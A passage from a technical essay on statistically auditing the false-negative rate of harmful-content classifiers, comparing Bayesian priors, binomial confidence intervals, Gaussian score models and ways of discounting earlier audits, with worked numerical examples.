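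For a finished classifier in the discrete model, this argument largely fails. Any Dirichlet prior over the bins implies a beta prior on the FNR, and the FNR's posterior depends on the harmful sample only through the number of misses and catches. An auditor who places the prior on the bins still has to make the difficult choice, but in a form that is harder to see, as the 16-bin example shows. The auditor is also likely to know more about the FNR, which earlier audits may have measured, than about the share of harmful posts that score between 0.31 and 0.37.

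The objection is stronger in other settings. When a classifier learns from the same sample, its error rate on that sample is a biased estimate of its future error rate, and updating a beta prior on those errors gives a biased estimate too. In Dalton's Gaussian model, the estimate also depends on how far the harmful items lie from the classifier's decision boundary, so two narrow misses can give a different estimate from two wide ones. A prior on the feature-label distribution also helps an auditor compare several thresholds, because it gives consistent estimates for all of them. Separate beta priors could imply that raising the threshold reduces the number of misses, which is impossible.

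For a single audit at a single threshold, a beta prior directly on the false-negative rate is simpler and more transparent than a Dirichlet prior, and it loses nothing.

### The posterior mean and the upper bound

The posterior mean is the right number for predicting totals. If a platform receives 1,000 harmful posts a day and the estimated FNR is 5.8%, it should expect about 58 misses a day. But operators and regulators often want to know whether the FNR is below some limit, which they can't determine from the mean.

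Two misses in 50 give an estimated FNR of 5.8%, but they aren't enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the FNR is below 10%. Under the uniform prior, the 95% upper bound is 11.8%, and there is a 10% probability that the FNR is 10% or higher. There is also a 43% probability that it is higher than the estimate.

Using the posterior mean also assumes squared-error loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. In practice, overestimating the false-negative rate may lead an operator to spend money on unnecessary improvements, while underestimating it may lead the operator to deploy a classifier that lets through too much harm.

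Changing this assumption gives the auditor an upper bound. Suppose that each point of underestimation adds a loss of u and each point of overestimation adds a loss of o. Raising the reported number slightly reduces the loss at rate u if the true FNR is higher and increases it at rate o if the true FNR is lower. The best number to report is the one at which these expected effects balance, where the probability that the true FNR is lower equals u / (u + o). If underestimates are 19 times as bad as overestimates, this probability is 19/20, and the best report is the 95% upper bound. The 95% level is a convention, but an operator can use this ratio to judge whether it is strict enough.

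The auditor should calculate the bound from the beta distribution itself, which any statistical software can do. A common shortcut adds 1.645 standard deviations to the mean, as if the posterior were bell-shaped. For two misses in 50 this gives 11.0% instead of 11.8%, and for no misses it gives 5.0% instead of 5.7%. The posterior has a long tail towards high rates, so in both cases the shortcut understates the bound and makes the classifier look safer.

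### How the intervals compare

The interval from a uniform prior has three natural alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every rate within about two standard errors of k/m, with the standard error calculated at that rate rather than at k/m. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of the posterior under a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior.

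The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for an audit of 50 harmful items. The last column shows coverage, which is the share of repeated audits whose interval contains the true FNR, when that rate is 2%.

| Method | No misses | Two misses | Coverage at a true FNR of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 92% |
| Uniform prior | 0% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 13.5% | 92% |
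| Jeffreys | 0% to 4.9% | 0.8% to 12.2% | 98% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% | 98% |

The normal approximation, which uses the ordinary standard error, has very poor coverage because 36% of these audits find no misses and report an interval of zero width. The coverage figures for the other methods don't reliably rank them, because coverage jumps as the true rate changes. These jumps occur because k, the number of misses found, can only be a whole number. At a true FNR of 2.1%, the Wilson interval's coverage is 98% instead of 92%.

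The intervals are closely related. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval equals the Bayesian bound for a prior of one imaginary miss and no catches. The uniform prior also includes one imaginary catch, so its upper limits are slightly lower. The centre of the Wilson interval is (k + 1.92) / (m + 3.84), which is equivalent to adding nearly two misses and two catches to the sample.

Bowyer and colleagues tested most of these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 datasets for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. They repeated the experiment five times. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed data, also contained the true rate too rarely. The Wilson and uniform-prior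 intervals had close to the correct coverage even in small samples, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The uniform prior was guaranteed to do well because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed. Every interval then has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true rate, so the average coverage over many datasets must be 95%. The main experiment is evidence about the other methods, but for the Bayesian method it mostly checks that the code works. It also provides little evidence about good safety classifiers, since only a tenth of the simulated error rates would be below 10%.

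Their additional tests are more informative. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from narrower distributions, including Beta(100, 20) (error rates of around 17%). The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the problem faded as the samples grew. Tests with success rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, using 3,000 datasets each, gave broadly similar results. For an audit, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow, but these tests don't cover error rates below 5%.

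A newer study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), fills part of this gap. It presents evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. For yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo ran 2,000 simulations per setting, with the true pass rate fixed at 12 values between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten points of 0% or 100%. Because the rates were fixed, no method could benefit from matching their distribution. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the full set's average as the truth. The Jeffreys and Wilson intervals scored best in the simulations and had good coverage on both simulated and real data. The package uses Wilson by default, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would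 rule out an audit with ten harmful items.

Arawjo ranked the methods by interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true rate. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true rate and the nearer end of the interval. The score penalises errors in both directions equally, so it has the same drawback for safety as squared error.

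After no misses in 50 harmful examples, the Jeffreys prior gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.8%. A classifier with an FNR of 4% would have no misses in 13% of such audits, and the auditor would then report a bound that is too low. The uniform prior gives a bound of 5.7%, which is too low for a classifier with an FNR of 6%, but this error would occur in only 4.5% of audits. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 5.8%, and the method gives a bound below the true FNR in at most 5% of audits, whatever the true FNR is. An auditor who needs an upper bound after few or no misses should therefore prefer Clopper–Pearson or the uniform prior to Jeffreys, even though Jeffreys has a better interval score.

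All these methods also assume that the harmful items are independent draws. That is doubtful if, for example, 20 of the 50 are near-copies from one spam campaign, since the classifier will probably catch all of them or none. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar problem with test questions that came in groups, each with its own success rate. Methods that ignored the groups had poor coverage in small samples, as did a standard correction to the normal approximation. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to 95% coverage. Its coverage remained good when they changed the distribution of the overall success rate, but the variation between groups always followed the distribution that the model assumed.

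## Estimating the false-negative rate from classifier scores

Counting uses only whether the classifier flagged or allowed each harmful item. The item's score also shows how narrowly the classifier caught or missed it. An auditor can use this information by assuming that the scores of harmful items follow a curve of known shape, such as the Gaussian (normal) bell curve. The auditor then only has to estimate the curve's position and width from the labelled items, and the FNR is the area under the curve below the threshold.

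### The Gaussian model for a single score

Many classifiers give each item a score p between 0 and 1, and a good classifier's scores for harmful items pile up just below 1. That is nothing like a bell curve. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), spread these scores over the whole number line. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use a general version of this transformation for the same reason. The FNR stays the same because the transformation keeps the items in order, so anything below the threshold before is still below it afterwards. (The auditor needs unrounded scores, since a score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds.)

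Suppose the transformed scores of harmful items have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the transformed threshold is t. Then

FNR = Φ((t − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z.

The auditor knows neither μ nor σ and needs a prior for both. The standard reference prior is flat over μ and over the logarithm of σ, so it favours no particular position or scale. Dalton's general formula for Gaussian data covers this prior. The prior integrates to infinity, so it isn't a true probability distribution, but the posterior is one once the audit has two different scores.

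The Bayesian estimate of the FNR is the probability that the next harmful item will score below t. That item's score differs from the sample mean x̄ for two reasons: items vary around μ, with variance σ², and x̄ itself misses μ, with variance σ²/m. The total variance is σ²(1 + 1/m). Replacing the unknown σ with the sample standard deviation s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. The estimate is therefore

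P(T < (t − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m))),

where T has a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the audit with two misses in 50 harmful items, the threshold is t = 0 in log-odds if the classifier flags items with p of at least 0.5. If the 50 transformed scores have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives an estimated false-negative rate of P(T < −1.73) with 49 degrees of freedom, or 4.5%. Putting x̄ and s straight into Φ would ignore the uncertainty about both and give 4.0%. The posterior standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% upper bound is about 8.5%. For the same audit, counting misses with a uniform prior gave a standard deviation of 3.2 points and an upper bound of 11.8%.

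The same posterior gives estimates for other thresholds. Lowering t to −1 (p = 0.27) would reduce the estimated FNR from 4.5% to 1.5%. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) uses a similar posterior to find thresholds that probably meet a required recall and precision.

### How many labels the assumed shape replaces

The gain over counting follows from the large-sample variances of the two estimates. Let z = (t − μ)/σ, the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations. In a normal sample, x̄ and s vary independently, with variances of σ²/m and about σ²/(2m). An error in x̄ shifts the estimated z by the same amount in units of σ, and an error in s shifts it by z times as much. The variance of the estimated z is therefore about (1 + z²/2)/m. A small change in z changes the FNR by φ(z) times that amount, where φ is the height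 of the standard bell curve, so

variance from scores ≈ φ(z)² × (1 + z²/2) / m,

variance from counting = FNR × (1 − FNR) / m.

The gain is the second variance divided by the first. The table also shows roughly how many harmful items each method needs to reach a standard error equal to half the FNR.

| True FNR | Gain from scores | Items needed by counting | Items needed with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
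| 20% | 1.5 | 16 | 11 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 76 | 40 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 396 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 3,996 | 262 |

Factories have long used this gain to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The textbook chapter *Variables Sampling Plans* gives the example of a test that should accept 95% of batches with 1% defective items and only 10% of batches with 4.6% defective. An inspector who counts defects needs 172 items, while one who measures each item and assumes a normal distribution needs 63. This 2.7-fold reduction is between the gains of 3.8 and 1.9 in the table. If the inspector also knows the standard deviation from experience, 21 items are enough.

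An auditor rarely knows the standard deviation, so shouldn't use a formula that treats it as known. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* (Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock, 2015) estimates medical proportions in the same way, such as the share of babies below 2,500 grams. Its standard error allows for uncertainty in the mean but not in the standard deviation. At an FNR of 1%, this would make the standard error about half as large as it should be.

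The gain from using scores is largest where the audit has the least evidence to support it. At an FNR of 0.1%, the 262 items that suffice with scores would contain about 0.26 misses on average. About three-quarters of such audits would include no misses, so their FNR estimate would be the area of the tail below the threshold, under a curve fitted only to items above it.

### Harm that the classifier doesn't recognise

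Suppose that 5% of harmful items are of a kind the classifier doesn't recognise, such as threats in new slang, and that it scores them all far below the threshold. The scores of the other 95% follow a bell curve with its mean three standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier misses only 0.13% of those. The true FNR is then 5% + 0.95 × 0.13%, or about 5.1%.

The probability that 30 labelled harmful items include none of the unrecognised kind is 0.95^30, or 21%. If the 30 scores then have the mean and standard deviation typical of recognised items, the Gaussian estimate is

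P(T < −3 / √(1 + 1/30)) = P(T < −2.95) ≈ 0.3%,

with 29 degrees of freedom. This is about a sixteenth of the true rate. The 95% upper bound of the Gaussian posterior doesn't help either, because it is only about 1.1%. A prior that is flat over σ² instead of log σ raises the estimate to just 0.4%. The counting estimate is also far too low, at 0%, but its exact 95% upper limit after no misses in 30 is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, which safely covers the truth.

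The other 79% of audits include at least one unrecognised item. One such item scoring three standard deviations below the threshold would raise the Gaussian estimate to about 3.6%, close to the counting estimate of 1 in 30. The Gaussian model therefore gives a good estimate here only when the auditor could have found the problem by counting alone. An auditor would need 59 harmful items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unrecognised item.

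More labels don't always correct the estimate. If the unrecognised items' scores follow a bell curve of the same width, centred one standard deviation below the threshold, the true FNR is 4.3%, but a single bell curve fitted to an unlimited number of harmful items would still give 1.7%. Dalton's proof that the estimate converges to the truth doesn't apply here, because the true distribution is outside the uncertainty class.

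### Dalton's experiments with the wrong shape

Dalton tested how well the Gaussian error estimator works when the data aren't Gaussian. The tests used Johnson distributions, which let an experimenter set skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (roughly, the heaviness of the tails) separately. Each sample had 30 labelled items with one feature, drawn from two equally common classes with mirror-image distributions. Dalton trained a linear classifier on each sample, estimated its error from the same sample, and compared the estimate with the true error. Dalton repeated this 100,000 times for each distribution.

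With Gaussian classes, the best possible classifier would have had an error of 25%. The Bayesian estimator with a flat prior had an RMS of about 0.060, against 0.070 for inserting the sample means and variances into the error formula and 0.073 for the next best alternative. Dalton then changed the shape of the class distributions while holding the mean and variance fixed. With symmetrical distributions, the Bayesian estimator remained the best of those tested for kurtosis between about 1.5 and 7.0, where a Gaussian has 3. It was also robust to skewness, particularly when the two classes were skewed away from each other, and in some of those cases it was more accurate than with Gaussian data.

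Knight, Ivanov and Dougherty (2014), in *MCMC implementation of the optimal Bayesian classifier for non-Gaussian models*, cite this line of research as evidence that performance "held up well" under incorrect assumptions. That is reasonable for errors near 25%, but it says little about low false-negative rates. In Dalton's tests, the ideal threshold was only 0.67 standard deviations from each class mean, where curves with the same mean and variance have fairly similar areas. Further out they differ enormously, as four familiar symmetrical distributions show:

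| Distribution | Kurtosis | Area more than 0.67 standard deviations below the mean | Area more than 3 standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 31% | 0% |
| Normal | 3 | 25% | 0.13% |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 23% | 0.43% |
| Laplace | 6 | 19% | 0.72% |

All four have kurtosis within the range that Dalton's estimator tolerated. If the scores followed a Laplace distribution with its mean three standard deviations above the threshold, an auditor who assumed a normal curve would underestimate the FNR more than fivefold. Dalton also warned that the results depend heavily on the settings. For example, when even the best possible classifier has an error rate of 45%, the Bayesian estimator isn't the most accurate for Gaussian data.

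Another experiment used gene measurements from the 295 breast cancer patients, 180 with a good prognosis and 115 with a bad one. Dalton repeatedly drew between 20 and 70 patients, trained a classifier on up to five genes, and used the remaining patients to approximate the true error. The Bayesian estimator with a flat prior and no restriction on how the genes varied together usually did well against the alternatives. A version that assumed the genes were uncorrelated and equally variable sometimes did very well, but could lose its advantage as the sample grew. The data suited the method, because a test on all 295 patients had found no significant departure from a normal distribution for any of the gene sets. An auditor with 30 harmful items can't check for normality as thoroughly before using the method.

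### Why the sample can't verify its own tail

An auditor should still check the fit. *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution* (Scholz, 2008) describes two approaches. A QQ-plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal distribution, and the points should lie near a straight line. Formal tests measure the gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and that of the fitted normal. The Anderson–Darling test is probably the best of these for an FNR because it gives extra weight to the tails.

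Neither approach is reassuring with few items. Scholz plots samples of eight drawn from a normal distribution, and some of the plots look strongly curved. Even with large samples, the points at the ends can stray from the line, so whether a tail looks straight isn't good evidence for or against normality.

A sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including nothing from the lowest 1% of the distribution. A normality test on such a sample can detect that the middle is lopsided, but it has little power to detect a poor fit confined to that lowest 1%. The problem is worse in the example with unrecognised harm. When the sample contains none of the unrecognised items, the 30 scores are a sample from a normal distribution. A test at the 5% level will then reject normality 5% of the time, as it would if the unrecognised kind didn't exist, and no other test of the same scores could do better.

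Trying several transformations and keeping the one that passes weakens the test further, because the auditor has selected the version of the data that looks most normal. The choice can matter even in large samples. Sauzet and colleagues compared the rates of premature birth among 856 first-time mothers and 874 other mothers. A normal curve fitted to transformed pregnancy lengths gave a difference of 1.9 percentage points, while a skew-normal curve, which has an extra parameter for asymmetry, gave 1.0.

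The number of misses provides a simple check on the fitted curve. If the FNR were really 0.3%, two or more misses in 30 would occur in only about 0.4% of audits, so an auditor who finds two should abandon the curve. Finding none could reflect either a good classifier or an unlucky sample.

### Mixtures and other flexible curves

If one bell curve is too rigid, an auditor can use several. The FNR is then a weighted sum of the areas below the threshold:

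FNR = w₁Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁) + w₂Φ((t − μ₂)/σ₂) + …,

where each weight w is the share of harmful items belonging to that component. Medical statisticians use such mixtures to estimate ROC curves, which plot the share of sick patients that a test detects against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. *Modelling Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves Using Gaussian Mixtures* (2014) reports a better fit than with one normal curve per group. For a classifier audit at a fixed threshold, only the curve for harmful items matters.

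The simplest mixture for the example above has one bell curve for recognised harm and a share w of unrecognised harm that the classifier always misses. With a uniform prior on w and no unrecognised items among 30, the posterior for w is Beta(1, 31), which has a mean of 3.1% and a 95% upper bound of 9.2%. Adding the recognised items that the classifier misses brings the upper bound on the FNR to about 9.5%, the same as the exact limit from counting. The scores' advantage over counting therefore largely disappears once the auditor allows for unrecognised harm, because the single bell curve was precise only by assuming there was none.

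An auditor can use a Dirichlet process mixture without fixing the number of components. *ROCnReg* (2020), a software package for ROC curves, offers this model. The model's prior has a centring distribution, which describes where components are likely to be, and a precision parameter α. *Impact of methodological assumptions and covariates on the cutoff estimation* (2024) limits the mixture to a finite number of normal components, which makes it easier to compute.

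Here α behaves much like the prior weight of a beta distribution. After m harmful items, the probability that the next one comes from a new component is α/(α + m). With α = 1 and m = 30, this is 3.2%. If half of such items would score below the threshold under the centring distribution, they add 1.6 points to the FNR and raise the estimate in the example from 0.3% to roughly 2%. This is closer to the true 5.1%, but the improvement comes entirely from the prior. Counting with the Jeffreys prior would also give 0.5/31, or 1.6%.

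The Bayesian bootstrap, which *ROCnReg* and *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) both describe, assumes no curve. It repeatedly gives the observed scores random weights that add up to one and recalculates the ROC curve. At a fixed threshold, each recalculated FNR is the total weight of the missed items, so its distribution is Beta(k, m − k). This works tolerably with several misses, but with none, every recalculated FNR is zero and the interval again has zero width.

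The difficulty is knowing which distribution shape to choose, since computation is no longer much of an obstacle to using a realistic one. Knight and colleagues showed how to calculate the Bayesian error estimate by simulation for any parametric distribution and prior, and applied the method to gene-sequencing data that a Gaussian would fit badly.

### Adding the scores of unlabelled items

An operator has scores for all of its traffic, not just the labelled items. Welinder and colleagues model these scores as a mixture of two curves, one for harmless items and one for harmful items, in unknown proportions. The likelihood of a labelled item comes from the curve for its class, and that of an unlabelled item comes from the weighted sum of both curves. The unlabelled scores therefore help estimate both curves, and recall is the area under the harmful curve above the threshold.

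Welinder and colleagues tested the method on pedestrian detectors and other image classifiers, using datasets of about 800 to 2,000 items. With 20 labels, it was usually much more accurate than an estimate from the labels alone. But for one classifier of handwritten digits, the assumed curves fitted the scores badly and the result was biased. They also compared several families of curves on 78 sets of scores, each from one class. A truncated normal was among the three best fits for 48 of the sets and a gamma distribution for 53, so an auditor has no strong reason to expect a normal curve.

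Shanmugam and colleagues build each curve from the data by placing a small bump at each score, so they don't have to choose a family of curves. Their method also combines the scores of several classifiers. They tested it on five datasets, including one of toxic online comments, with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items. Across the binary tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. Its advantage over using labels alone shrank from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 1.6-fold with 100.

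These results are impressive, but they don't include the FNR, and accuracy barely reflects misses when harm is rare. The smallest gain, 2.2-fold, was for the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how a classifier handles the positive class. The average error for that metric was 8.5 points.

Low prevalence makes unlabelled scores much less informative about misses. *ssROC* (2023), a method for evaluating algorithms that identify patients with a given condition, uses the labelled items to estimate the probability of a positive label at each score and applies it to the unlabelled items. On the invented platform with 100,000 posts, 0.5% of the 99,375 allowed posts are harmful. An auditor who estimated this share as 0.1% would be off by 0.4 percentage points, but would calculate about 99 misses instead of 500 and an FNR of 17% instead of 50%.

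Unrecognised harm is harder still to find this way. If it made up 5% of that platform's 1,000 harmful posts, those 50 posts would have scores much like those of the 99,000 harmless ones and would form no visible bump in the score distribution. A second classifier with different weaknesses might score them highly, which is a good reason to use several classifiers, as Shanmugam and colleagues do. But classifiers can share weaknesses, and then only a human label on an allowed post will reveal the miss.

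## Setting the prior

When an audit finds only a few harmful items, much of the Bayesian estimate comes from the prior. Zollanvari and Dougherty (2016), in *Incorporating prior knowledge induced from stochastic differential equations*, call building a prior "the highest hurdle" in Bayesian methods. They use known equations for how a process changes over time to limit which distributions are possible. No such equations describe how people write threats or scams, so an auditor has to rely on past data and judgement. This raises the question of how close to the truth a prior must be to be worth using.

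### When a prior beats counting

Let ε be the true FNR, and suppose the auditor uses a beta prior with mean μ and weight A. After k misses in m harmful items, the estimate is (k + Aμ) / (m + A). Over repeated audits, k averages mε and has variance mε(1 − ε). The estimate therefore has a bias of A(μ − ε) / (m + A) and a variance of mε(1 − ε) / (m + A)². The mean-square error is the squared bias plus the variance:

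MSE = [A²(μ − ε)² + mε(1 − ε)] / (m + A)².

The counting estimator has no bias, so its MSE is just its variance, ε(1 − ε) / m. The Bayesian estimate has the smaller MSE when

A²(μ − ε)² < ε(1 − ε) × [(m + A)² / m − m].

The square bracket simplifies to 2A + A²/m, and dividing both sides by A² gives

(μ − ε)² < ε(1 − ε) × (2/A + 1/m).

The right-hand side shrinks as A grows, so a stronger prior has to be closer to the truth. When A is so large that the data hardly matter, 2/A is close to zero, and the prior mean has to lie within one standard error (that of the counting estimator) of the truth.

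For a Beta(1, 49) prior, which has a mean of 2% and a weight of 50, and an audit with 50 harmful items, the condition becomes (0.02 − ε)² < 0.06 × ε(1 − ε). This holds when the true rate ε is between about 0.4% and 9%.

| True FNR | Average Bayesian estimate | RMS of Bayesian estimate (points) | RMS of counting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
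| 9% | 5.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 11% | 9.4 | 5.7 |

If the true miss rate is 2%, the prior halves the typical error, which would otherwise take four times as many labels. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the prior makes the estimate worse, but only by about half a percentage point and in the cautious direction. The prior does the most damage when the classifier is much worse than expected. In the last row, a classifier that misses 20% of harmful items gets an average estimate of 11%.

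### How much the prior has already decided

A Beta(1, 49) prior gives 92% probability to an FNR below 5% before anyone has labelled any items. If the operator wants to release a classifier once this probability reaches 95%, ten harmful items without a miss are enough, because they update the prior to Beta(1, 59), which gives 95.2%.

Under a uniform prior, the same ten items give a probability of only 43%, and the auditor would need 58 harmful items without a miss to reach 95%. The difference is 48 items because a uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 49) after 48 harmful items without a miss. An auditor who adopts Beta(1, 49) is therefore claiming to know as much as they would learn from labelling about 4,800 random items at 1% prevalence.

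If the claim is wrong and the true FNR is 10%, the operator still has a 35% chance of releasing the classifier after testing it on ten harmful items.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when manufacturers propose priors for their own trials. Its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that a trial may need a new design if its prior probability of success is too high. In the example, the prior alone gives an 83% chance of finding no misses in ten. An auditor can easily calculate this figure in advance, and should probably use a lighter prior or label more items if it is that high.

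Making the prior lighter by reducing A can make a clean audit look like strong confirmation of a low FNR. Keeping the mean at 2% and cutting the weight to 10 gives Beta(0.2, 9.8). At a true FNR of 20%, its average estimate is 17%, which is closer than the 11% from the heavier Beta(1, 49). But after no misses in 50, its 95% upper bound is about 1.7%, compared with 3.0% for Beta(1, 49). The bound is lower because a beta prior with less than one imaginary miss concentrates its probability near zero. An auditor who wants an upper bound should keep at least one imaginary miss and remove imaginary catches instead. Beta(1, 9), for example, has a weight of 10 and a mean of 10%.

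### Narrow and wide priors in simulation

Dalton tested what happens when a prior is narrow but centred on the wrong value, using two bins and two equally common classes. An item from one class fell into the first bin with probability p, and an item from the other class with probability 1 − p. Dalton gave the Bayesian estimator a range of priors for p, with means from 0.5 to 0.9. The wide priors carried as much weight as five imaginary items per class, and the narrow ones as much as 50. Each simulation trained a classifier on a small sample and estimated its error from the same sample, repeating both steps ten million times.

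With a total sample of n = 5, each class has two or three real items, so the narrow priors outweighed the data by about 20 to one. At n = 20 they still outweighed it by five to one. At both sample sizes, a narrow prior was extremely accurate when p was close to the prior's mean, but its accuracy fell quickly as p moved away. In another set of runs with p fixed at 0.8, the narrow prior centred on 0.8 did very well, while the one centred on 0.5 did worse than leave-one-out and improved only slowly as the sample grew. The wide priors gave up some accuracy but avoided these failures.

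Uniform priors again did poorly at very low error rates (here, p near 0 or 1), which are the rates expected of a good safety classifier. The break-even formula gives the same result. With μ = 0.5, A = 2 and m = 50, a uniform prior beats counting only if the true FNR is between 14% and 86%. At a true FNR of 2%, the uniform prior has an RMS error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for counting. Dalton fixed the problem with a prior that favoured values of p near 0 and 1, but this made the estimates worse near 0.5. A uniform prior is still reasonable for an upper bound, but a poor choice for a point estimate.

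### Where prior information comes from

An auditor who wants something better than a uniform prior has to find evidence for it. The FDA recommends looking for as many good sources as possible and including unfavourable studies, because leaving them out creates bias. It prefers studies with a similar protocol and target population, run at around the same time. According to the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* on its newer draft guidance for drug trials, the search should be systematic so that it doesn't miss any relevant source.

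The best source for the prior in a safety audit is usually an earlier audit of the same classifier that used random sampling and the same written policy. Even this prior can be too favourable. People who want to post harmful content learn what gets through and post more of it, so the FNR of an unchanged classifier tends to rise. The earlier FNR may also be too low because of how the classifier was chosen. If an operator compared five versions on the same 50 harmful items and kept the one with the fewest misses, some of that version's advantage was probably luck.

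An audit of a classifier is weaker evidence about its error rate once the classifier has been retrained. The FDA considers earlier generations of a medical device informative when the changes are minor, partly because devices usually work by physical, local effects that are predictable. The effects of retraining are harder to predict, since it can change the classifier's decision on any item. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, an audit of the old version would have been little help in estimating what the new one missed. If an operator retrains to reduce false alarms, the auditor also has reason to expect more misses than before.

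If there is no earlier audit, figures for similar classifiers can help, but the large platforms' reports to the EU imply FNRs from 1% to more than 99%. A prior that reflected this whole range would be almost flat. An auditor could narrow it by using only the most comparable platform, but would then have to explain the choice, and a vendor will find reasons to compare itself with the platform that has the lowest FNR.

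Benchmarks offer many more harmful items. However, vendors choose which benchmark results to publish, and they may have tuned the classifier on similar examples or the same ones. Benchmark items also tend to be clear cases, because benchmark creators often discard items on which annotators disagree. Some benchmarks are deliberately difficult and may make a classifier look worse than it is in ordinary use. The larger danger is that a benchmark has so many items that it outweighs the audit data. If each of the 1,100 or so unsafe prompts in TRACE counted as much in the prior as one audited item, they would have 99% of the weight in an audit with ten harmful items.

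The remaining source for a prior is expert judgement. The FDA calls priors based on opinion potentially problematic and warns that they may hurt the chances of approval if its advisers disagree with the experts. The people who know a classifier best are often its builders, who can list the failures they have seen but not the unnoticed ones, which matter most to an audit.

If an auditor does use experts, it is better to ask them about error rates than about the parameters of a beta distribution. An expert might say that they expect an FNR of about 2%, with a one-in-20 chance that it exceeds 6%. Beta(1, 49) matches these answers almost exactly. The auditor can then ask whether the expert is as confident as someone who had watched the classifier catch 48 harmful items in a row. Many experts would probably revise their answers.

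### Discounting old evidence

Old evidence is rarely worthless, but it should count for less than new labels. How much less depends on how far the FNR is likely to have moved. Suppose it typically changes by τ between one audit and the next. An old audit with m₀ harmful items then predicts the current FNR with a variance of about ε(1 − ε)/m₀ + τ². A beta prior has a variance of about ε(1 − ε)/A, so the two match when

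1/A = 1/m₀ + τ² / [ε(1 − ε)].

If the FNR is around 2% and typically moves by two percentage points, an old audit with 200 harmful items is worth about as much as 39 new ones. An old audit with 1,100 is worth 47, and one of any size is worth at most 49. Beta(1, 49) is therefore about the most confident prior an auditor could justify on these assumptions.

A hierarchical model estimates τ from the data. It treats the FNRs in different audits as related but not identical, and gives old audits more influence when the results are similar. The FDA favors this approach because it benefits from good prior information and gives some protection against earlier results that were too optimistic. But it needs several earlier audits to work well, and with only one or two, the auditor has to assume a value for τ.

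A power prior discounts the old data directly by raising its likelihood to a power δ between 0 and 1. With count data, each old item then counts as δ of an item. Suppose last year's audit found four misses in 200 and δ is 0.2. Starting from a uniform prior, the auditor adds 0.8 misses and 39.2 catches to get Beta(1.8, 40.2), with a mean of 4.3%. If the new audit finds ten misses in 50, the estimated miss rate is 12.8%. It would be 6.0% with no discount and 21.2% if the auditor ignored last year's audit.

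With a fixed δ, the old data keep the same influence however badly they disagree with the new. A robust mixture prior avoids this by combining an informative prior with a vague one. For example, the auditor might give 80% probability to Beta(1, 49), the case where past experience still applies, and 20% to a uniform prior, where it doesn't. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities according to how well each prior predicted the number of misses. The final estimate is the average of the two separate estimates, weighted by the updated probabilities. Here is the result for an audit with 50 harmful items:

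| Misses in 50 | Updated probability of Beta(1, 49) | Estimate from Beta(1, 49) alone | Estimate from mixture | Estimate from uniform prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 76% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 7% | 11.0% | 20.5% | 21.2% |

The mixture keeps nearly all the benefit of the informative prior when the data are consistent with it, and almost discards that prior after ten misses. After five misses, more than twice the number expected under the informative prior, the mixture still relies on it almost as much as before. It also adjusts more slowly in smaller audits. Two misses in ten only reduce the probability of Beta(1, 49) from 80% to 50%, which gives an estimate of 15%.

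A clean result in a small audit is harder to interpret. After no misses in ten, the mixture gives a 94% probability that the FNR is below 5%, up from 75% before the audit. Much of this increase comes from ruling out very poor classifiers, which the uniform component allowed for but nobody expected. If the auditor replaces that component with Beta(2, 18), which describes a mediocre classifier with an FNR of around 10%, the same result gives a probability of only 89%.

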